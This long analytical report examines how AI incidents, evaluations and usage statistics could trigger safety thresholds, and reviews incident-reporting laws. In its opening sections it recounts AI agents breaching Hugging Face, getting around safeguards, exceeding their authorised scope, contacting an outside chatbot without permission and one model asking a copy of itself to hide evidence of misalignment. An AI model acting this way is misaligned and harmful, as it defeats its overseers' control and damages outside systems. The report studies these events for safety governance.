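On the other hand, tests had missed the long-running model's behaviour, which OpenAI discovered by letting a small group of employees use it under supervision. A test of hacking skill measures whether a model can break into a system, not whether it will do so while working on something else. Incidents provided the first evidence of this tendency. OpenAI described its experience with the model on 20 July, the same day it realised that its agents had breached Hugging Face. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access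 several weeks earlier. That record covered only one model in one setting and didn't indicate what agents were doing in a cybersecurity evaluation elsewhere in the company.

The breach also prompted the first large response of the summer, as OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The Astra evaluations came about two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in some training, citing both the breach and the evidence on Astra. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

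The two influences can't be separated completely. Axios reports that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its training systems, which suggests that the breach was the main reason for the pause.

The incidents led to broader restrictions than the tests did. OpenAI stopped work on several models after the July breach and again in September. By contrast, the August finding led to restrictions on Astra and other cyber-related work, and the later test results delayed one release. This makes sense because a breach may reveal a weakness in systems that all the models share, while a test mostly provides information about the model tested.

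OpenAI's framework required it to respond to the Astra tests, which was a clear advantage over its pauses after the incidents. The company had defined a Critical model in advance, and it acted the day after concluding that it couldn't rule one out. The pauses were decisions it made at the time, and a company under more commercial pressure could have carried on after the same breach.

Outsiders cannot tell whether incidents played a part in Anthropic's decision to delay training new models, because Anthropic had set no rule beforehand for when to do so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and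 paused its riskier training environments. It later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it had made that decision independently of any incidents.

### Incidents that become tests and triggers

OpenAI has since used the incidents to improve its tests. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. This is useful evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation, but, like a year without incidents, it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If Astra made no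 attempts in 100 tests, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

OpenAI followed a similar process with the long-running model. It turned the failures it had observed into new tests, then replayed a small set of the original situations with monitoring in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Incidents are valuable here because testers learn from them what to look for, and the company can then use tests built from them to find problems in the next model before anyone uses it.

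OpenAI has also written something close to an incident trigger for its own research. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

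OpenAI has also shortened the final step with Control Room, a system it announced in November. Control Room cuts off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). With these targets, the whole process would take about an hour after the monitors flag a problem. In July, the agents took about an hour and a half to go from the first recovered action to full control of an outside machine, and two days to enter Hugging Face's production systems. The new process should be quick enough to stop a similar attack if the monitors detect it early.

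The September incident was an early test of the monitoring. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's statement that a monitor detected the model's unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September and says training was paused for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun on the day of the incident or very soon after. This time, OpenAI stopped its most capable models over limited internet access, before any report of serious damage. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If that account is right, OpenAI responded much more slowly.

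GPT-6.1 Astra also shows how the two kinds of evidence have become mixed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, so the problem was found without waiting for it to harm a customer. But OpenAI had already learned from the summer's incidents to worry about this behaviour and test for it. The result concerned what the model tended to do, so OpenAI delayed the release without finding that the model had crossed a new capability threshold. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how it holds back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

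OpenAI's written policy has changed more slowly than its practice. In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines include a section on investigating incidents, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. It does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December.

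Around that time, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common standards for the industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the industry would set adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction.

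Perplexity would give companies a number to use in their thresholds, most of which lack one. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also has no direct connection with what went wrong in the summer, when models used their abilities in ways nobody had authorised.

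OpenAI's proposed criteria for the first threshold are more relevant, since they focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Incidents would be good evidence of whether they can. If a company's monitors repeatedly missed breaches and outsiders discovered them, as Hugging Face did in July, the company would struggle to argue that its monitoring was sufficient. But neither principle makes such a failure a trigger, so a company could pass a threshold, suffer a series of breaches and have no fixed obligation to reconsider until it approached the next threshold.

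## Whether the rate of harmful use can be measured

A company that could reliably count harmful requests could respond before a breach or an attack, because people often ask a model for help before they act. The natural metric is the number of harmful requests a model fulfils per million conversations. This rate is hard to interpret, and for the rarest harms it is also very hard to measure.

### Attempts, safeguards and help

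The damage people do with a model depends on how many of them attempt something harmful, what share of the attempts gets past the safeguards, and how much the model then helps. Clymer and colleagues estimate these separately in their safety case. A company reading its logs sees only a combined figure, and only for the cases its detectors notice:

recorded rate = attempts × share past safeguards × share noticed

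This formula leaves out how much an answer helps the user, which is what a capability threshold is about. In a plain count, a fulfilled request is one case whether the answer saved the user an afternoon or supplied a step they could never have worked out.

With invented figures, the recorded rate can halve for three different reasons:

| Situation | Attempts per million conversations | Share past safeguards | Share noticed | Recorded rate per million |
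|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Better safeguards | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Fewer attempts | 50 | 20% | 50% | 5 |
| Better concealment | 100 | 20% | 25% | 5 |

Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell these apart, even though better concealment doesn't make anyone safer. The model may also have become more capable, so that five answers now do more damage than ten did before.

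Changes in safeguards can also raise a usage metric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. A count of blocked requests would have risen about tenfold at launch even if users were asking for the same things. Some of the extra blocked requests were probably harmless, since OpenAI admits that the safeguards can get in the way of benign users.

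One way to separate the model's effect from its users' is to keep the conversations the same and change only the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the next model write the reply. An automated grader counts the replies that break a rule. Since the users' messages are identical, any difference between two models in the same simulation should come from the models.

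When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It predicted the size of the rate less well, and for GPT-5.4 its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model calls its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The method also can't predict how many new attempts a more capable model will attract.

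Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while one model was in service than when a new model replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A threshold set on the raw rate could easily trigger, or fail to trigger, for reasons unrelated to what the model can do.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model and one in 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 100. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, which make up more than 99% of its flags.

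If the harm doubles, the detector raises only 90 more flags. A total of about 10,000 typically varies by 100 or so in either direction by chance, so the company couldn't detect the increase.

More data would reduce the influence of chance. Among a billion conversations, the same doubling would add 9,000 flags, against chance variation of about 1,000. But the doubling could be detected reliably only if the false-positive rate stayed almost exactly constant. If that rate rose from 0.100% to 0.101%, perhaps because a news story had prompted more people to ask about a virus, the detector would add 10,000 flags, more than the doubling would.

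Statisticians have a standard correction for a detector's mistakes, often called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the detector flags 0.1009% of conversations. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0009%, and dividing that by 89.9% gives the true rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

The correction works only if the company knows the false-positive rate very precisely. Suppose the company believes that rate is 0.10% but it is actually 0.11%. The detector flags about 11,090 conversations, and the formula gives an estimate of 12 harmful conversations per 100,000, about twelve times the true figure. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.09%, the estimate is negative.

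To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company would have to run the detector on about 380,000 conversations known to be harmless. That precision would still allow the twelvefold error. To estimate the true rate of harmful use to within half its value, the company would need about 190 million such conversations.

Careful users of the formula therefore also report the uncertainty in the error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling both the models' results and the human-labelled examples used to measure the classifier's error rates. For a harm as rare as one in 100,000, a margin of error that accounts for this uncertainty would usually include zero.

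Another problem is that a detector can miss most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions, and estimated that it detected about a fifth of certain kinds of defect. If a judge like that reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its false alarms. If it reports no defects, setting an upper limit on how many there are requires independent data, such as human review.

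### What human review can repair

If reviewers can recognise the harm, the detector's false alarms mainly create extra work, because people can remove most of them by reading the flagged conversations. If reviewers read all 10,090 and judged them correctly, the company would have 90 confirmed cases. A later rise to 180 would stand out, because a count of 90 varies by only about ten through chance. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take about 840 hours, or a month for five people.

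Reading only a sample of the flags takes less work but gives a much less precise estimate. Among 1,000 randomly chosen flags, reviewers would expect to find nine harmful conversations. But they could also find nine if the true average were as low as about four per 1,000 or as high as about 17, so the company could still miss a doubling.

Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, the detector misses ten harmful conversations among the almost ten million it doesn't flag. Reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged conversations to find one harmful one.

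*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution used by the image-sharing company Pinterest. Each day, Pinterest randomly samples the content people viewed, giving items that its safety models score as risky a higher chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and people check part of it. The company gives items with a higher chance of selection less weight in the total, to avoid exaggerating the problem. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone, for the same amount of labelling.

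An AI company could sample conversations in the same way. The method would help least with harmful conversations that the company's safety models classify as harmless. These would rarely enter the sample, and each would carry so much weight that finding one could raise the estimate sharply.

Human judgement can also change a rate substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the UK police incident logs it classified. After human review and a statistical correction, the estimate fell to 5.0%. The correction relied on one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses to people in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

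For some harms, adding reviewers wouldn't help measure misuse. A student and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about growing cells, so reviewers could fully agree on what the model explained and still not know whether to count it as misuse.

### Published rates

The best-known figures concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as do 0.01% of messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million users. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, and warned that small changes in measurement could alter the figures significantly.

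These figures describe the users' condition, and many of those people would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. Measuring harm from the model would require knowing how often it responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced bad responses by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, but did not say how common they had been before.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, focusing on the model's side. A small Claude model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, and a larger one rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The larger model found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for instance because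 Claude had confirmed a delusion, and signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%.

Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human labels. More than 95% were within one severity level of the human label, but this only weakly supports the 0.076% figure, because a conversation that a human labeled "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would pass the check. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. It deliberately excluded users with malicious intent, so the study provides no estimate of misuse.

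OpenAI has also published rates for content that breaks its rules. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it used simulated deployment to forecast that 8.6 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. An earlier system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, estimated that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would comply, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000.

| Source | What it counted | Rate | Counted per |
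|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | 0.07% | User active in a given week |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The same | 0.01% | Message |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Consumer conversation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Forecast harassment violations, before other safeguards | 0.047% | Model output |
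| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Forecast harassment violations, before other safeguards | 0.0086% | Conversation turn |

OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people, based on their symptoms, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, based on Claude's possible effect on someone's beliefs. The similarity between the figures is therefore a coincidence, and neither confirms the other. If a person has 20 conversations in a week and shows signs of mania in one of them, that person counts fully towards a weekly user rate, but only one of the 20 conversations counts towards a conversation rate.

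Even figures from the same company may not be comparable. The two harassment forecasts suggest a fivefold improvement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had significantly changed its simulation method by the time of the later card, and it says the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Test scores can't replace these forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable.

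Companies mostly publish counts and case studies of deliberate misuse. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned from March 2025 onwards for breaking its cyber rules. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, 67.3% of these users had used AI for work such as writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. Anthropic rated 33% as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and the share jumped in the next six. This may be because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, which could raise the share again even if the attackers don't change.

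The 832 accounts can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. The same is true of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and which cover seven areas of harm. The radio station WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases "aren't typical misuse".

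Anthropic also publishes enforcement totals. In the first half of 2026, banned users made 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistaken may differ, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. In the same period, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known images. This method produces very few false alarms, so its counts are among the most reliable, but it can't detect new images.

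### What providers cannot see

These rates cover only part of how people use AI. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, software that uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of training. Excluding coding agents also matters, because the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used its coding tool, Claude Code.

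A company may fail to monitor conversations it keeps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Claude without its biological filters. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off flag logging, so the flag count for those chats would have been zero whatever the contractors had asked. Because Anthropic had kept the messages, it was still able to have Claude Sonnet 5 review them afterwards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the gap lasted eleven months and that discovering it led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

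Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually have no logs of their use. These models can also distort the rates of harmful use measured by companies that do keep logs. If a company strengthens its safeguards and its worst users move to an open-weight model, the company's rate falls while the harm continues elsewhere.

Harmful use can also go unnoticed when it is split across conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked only at single conversations, to protect privacy. Such a study would miss a person who divided a harmful project into 20 innocent-looking conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI has automated systems that search for patterns across conversations, which should help as long as the person stays with one company and OpenAI can link the accounts.

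Sharing data between companies would help measure harmful use by people who use several companies' AI systems. But *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the connection between a set of influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had found that connection.

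Outside researchers have even less data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this question with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of the conversations. On average, the resulting rates of bad behaviour were within roughly a factor of three of the rates in real use. For behaviour connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

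Publishing a sample of chats with users' consent would be a useful check on a company's claims about common failures, but much less useful for rare ones. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 chats with no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to three in 100,000. People who intend to commit a crime are also unlikely to agree to have their chats published.

### Denominators and detector settings

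A company also has to decide which total to divide by when it calculates a rate. If ten people among 100 million users are trying to make a biological weapon, and the company gains another 100 million ordinary users, the rate halves but the danger stays the same. For catastrophic misuse, the number of capable people trying matters more than their share of the traffic. With common harms, a steady rate can hide a growing number of victims. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they measured, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. That number would double if the chatbot's use doubled and the rate stayed the same.

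The overall rate of harm also depends on the mix of uses. In their data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. As a simplified example, if all conversations were either personal or about coding, and 1% of the personal ones and none of the coding ones caused harm, growth in coding from 40% to 70% of use would cut the overall rate from 0.6% to 0.3%, even though personal conversations were as risky as before. A company can avoid this misleading drop by reporting a separate rate for each kind of use, along with the total number of cases.

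Once a threshold depends on the rate, the company has an incentive to choose the definition and detector that produce the lowest figure, which it can do without falsifying anything. Suppose it makes the detector in the earlier example stricter, so that sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. For the same usage, the number of flags falls from about 10,090 to 1,060. Engineers could defend this as an improvement, because reviewers would spend much less time on false positives, but if the threshold were based on flags, harmful use would appear to have fallen by almost 90%.

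Pinterest's system has several protections against such changes. Its measurements don't lead to action against any content or user, and the labelling model is separate from the enforcement models, so someone who learns to get past enforcement may still be counted. When Pinterest updates the risk scores used for sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree. It also records which version of the policy, instructions and model produced each label, and can relabel old samples after a change.

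An AI company that adopted all of this would still be measuring itself. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have most of the early information about AI hazards and the least incentive to report it. An outside body could keep a secret set of labelled conversations and test each new version of the detector on them before the company used the results. It could also draw the review sample, so the company couldn't choose which conversations to leave out.

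### Tolerance monitoring

Some harms are present all the time at a low level, so there is no single event for a company to report. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions, and give psychological harm from chatbots as an example. A threshold that any occurrence could trigger would be triggered constantly, so they propose watching for abnormal changes in how often the harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects.

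Proposals for usage-based triggers borrow from finance. Banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance, and the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. An AI developer would measure its normal rate of a harm, set a limit on the rate or on its increase, and specify what it will do if the limit is exceeded. But its measurement would be less direct than a bank's count of missing money, because it has to rely on a classifier to identify harmful conversations.

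Detector errors matter less if the company tracks changes in the rate of harmful use. If the false-positive rate stays constant, false positives add the same amount to every measurement, and subtracting one measurement from another removes them. The company therefore needs a stable detector more than a perfect one. Measurements still vary by chance, so the harm has to be fairly common for a change to be detectable.

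Suppose a company accurately grades a million randomly chosen conversations each week and sets its threshold at a 20% rise in cases. If a harm normally occurs in one in 2,000 conversations, the company would expect 500 cases a week, and chance alone would almost never produce 600. If the harm occurs in only one in 100,000, it would expect ten cases, and chance alone would produce 12 or more in about three weeks out of ten.

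Pinterest uses a similar system. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas and can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. If the change is large enough, the system alerts a member of staff. The company then relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the result to experts before accepting that the rise is real. Dobi and colleagues warn that shifts in topics and label quality often cause more short-term variation than sampling does, so a limit based on sampling variation alone would be too tight.

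An AI company could also have the previous model answer the same conversations. If the old model does just as badly, the users have probably changed. If it does better, the company has reason to restrict or retrain the new model. This test would have been useful to Sharma and colleagues, who found that potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with new Claude models, but the data came from conversations users had chosen to submit as feedback, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the users were responsible.

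A company can also apply a tolerance before release. OpenAI forecast from a simulation that sexual content violating its rules would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It decided that the rate was still low and the model met its safety bar. That may have been reasonable, but if OpenAI had set in advance a tolerance of 20% for increases, it would have had to respond or explain its decision publicly. A company would also have to adjust for the number of categories it tests. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without this adjustment, which would produce about one false alarm on average across ten unchanged categories.

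Choosing the baseline is partly a moral decision, since whatever harm is already present is treated as normal. A limit on weekly increases also allows slow growth. Under a 20% limit, for example, the rate could rise by 2% every week and double in about 35 weeks. A sensible policy would therefore also set a fixed ceiling on the rate.

Comparing companies would require shared definitions, which Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on first. Categories are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's figure of 0.07% as covering suicidal ideation, but OpenAI counted explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15% of weekly users.

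Tolerance monitoring suits harms that are common, recognisable in the conversation and slow enough for a company to correct:

| Harm | Suitability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support for delusions, unhealthy dependence on a chatbot | Good | Fairly common, and users have little reason to hide it |
| Harassment and sexual content | Good | The harmful material is in the model's reply |
| Fraud | Partial | A fraudulent message can look ordinary, so banks' losses are a better measure |
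| Hacking | Poor to partial | Attackers hide, and much of their work resembles legitimate security research |
| Biological weapons | Poor | Attempts are too rare to produce a usable rate, and one success could be a catastrophe |

A tolerance, like any limit on harm, can't show that a model is below a capability threshold. For biological weapons, a company would do better to follow the one-way rule, investigate every credible case, and treat one confirmed instance of serious help as a trigger, much as O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

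## Whether incident records are complete enough to trigger a threshold

A single confirmed case of serious help can trigger a response only if it reaches a record that someone acts on. People first have to notice the event, connect it to an AI system, decide that it fits a definition, report it and count it, and some events drop out at each step.

### From event to record

Even companies that employ people to watch their systems can be slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI and apparently Anthropic were when their models breached other organisations. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, there may be nobody else to notice what it does.

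Investigators then have to determine whether AI contributed to the event. Gomez and colleagues examined an alleged terror plot involving the poison ricin, which Indian authorities disrupted. The accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody has confirmed that an AI model helped. A company with a chemical weapons threshold would want to know about this near miss if a model did help, but counting the plot would be a mistake if none did. The police would probably need the suspects' chat logs to find out. In cases of psychological harm, even the full conversation may not show whether the person would have become ill anyway.

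Someone must also decide that the event matters, and OpenAI's staff misjudged the June 2026 alert. A company can recognise a danger and not report it. One case Gomez and colleagues examined is an allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations, but that the company did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting.

Whoever keeps the record decides what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, has four entries for a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, but one for the sexualised images of real people that thousands of users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. A trigger based on the number of entries would give the campaigns four times the weight of the images.

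The losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI contributes to 1,000 serious events. People notice half of them and connect half of those to AI. A fifth of the remainder meet the legal definition, and companies report half of the ones that do. The record then contains

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 25

events, or 2.5% of the total. If every company obeyed the reporting law perfectly, the record would grow only to 50. If the definition covered everything that people had connected to AI, it would grow to 125, even with companies still reporting only half. In this example, the definition loses more events than disobedience does.

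### What the laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
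- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

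Only deception is reportable before anyone comes to harm. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt, and it might have no way of knowing that this had happened. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage would also make such a theft reportable, but they cite section 1107 of the Labor Code, which covers whistleblowers. The reporting duty uses the definition in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which includes only death and bodily injury.

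The definition also leaves out some obvious warnings of a larger attack. If someone made a toxin with a model's help and killed five people, the attack would probably not count, because it is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. A loss of control, by contrast, counts if it injures one person. The gap is therefore widest for deliberate misuse, which the biological thresholds address.

The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody and did much less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only as deception. It would do so only if the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely getting around its controls. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment seems to fit that category better, but OpenAI would still have to judge that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

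New York has copied these definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, after changes that brought it closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists the same four kinds of incident, with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion.

The EU has two sets of incident-reporting duties. The European Commission's *Article 73* covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models as such. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a single death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

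The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines for the developers that sign it. The code's list of reportable incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, so it goes further than the American laws and could well cover an event like the Hugging Face breach.

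| Rule | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities, which notify the Commission | Article 73 requires no publication |
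| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | Usually, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | AI Office | The Code requires no publication of reports |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
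| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four kinds | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |

### Deadlines, secrecy and the missing statistics

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a significant reversal, because the governor had proposed California's deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.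 Both states let a company amend a report later, so it can file before it knows everything.

The difference between California's and New York's deadlines could matter. The attack on Hugging Face began twelve days after the June alert at OpenAI. If the alert had been reportable, a company using all of California's 15 days could have filed after the attack began. New York's deadline would have left at least nine days to respond before the attack. But the alert would probably not have been reportable in either state, because no one had been hurt, so a shorter deadline would not have helped.

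A California report need only contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain it through a records request. CalMatters (2025) explains that state legislators and the governor may see reports, possibly with companies' trade secrets removed. Everyone else must rely on the yearly summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary, so there are no official public statistics for the law's first year.

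An empty first summary could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody was injured, or that companies decided their incidents didn't qualify. People outside the state government couldn't tell which, and if a summary did list incidents, they couldn't match an anonymised incident to the model that caused it. The summaries might help legislators decide whether to change the law, but they couldn't trigger restrictions on a particular model.

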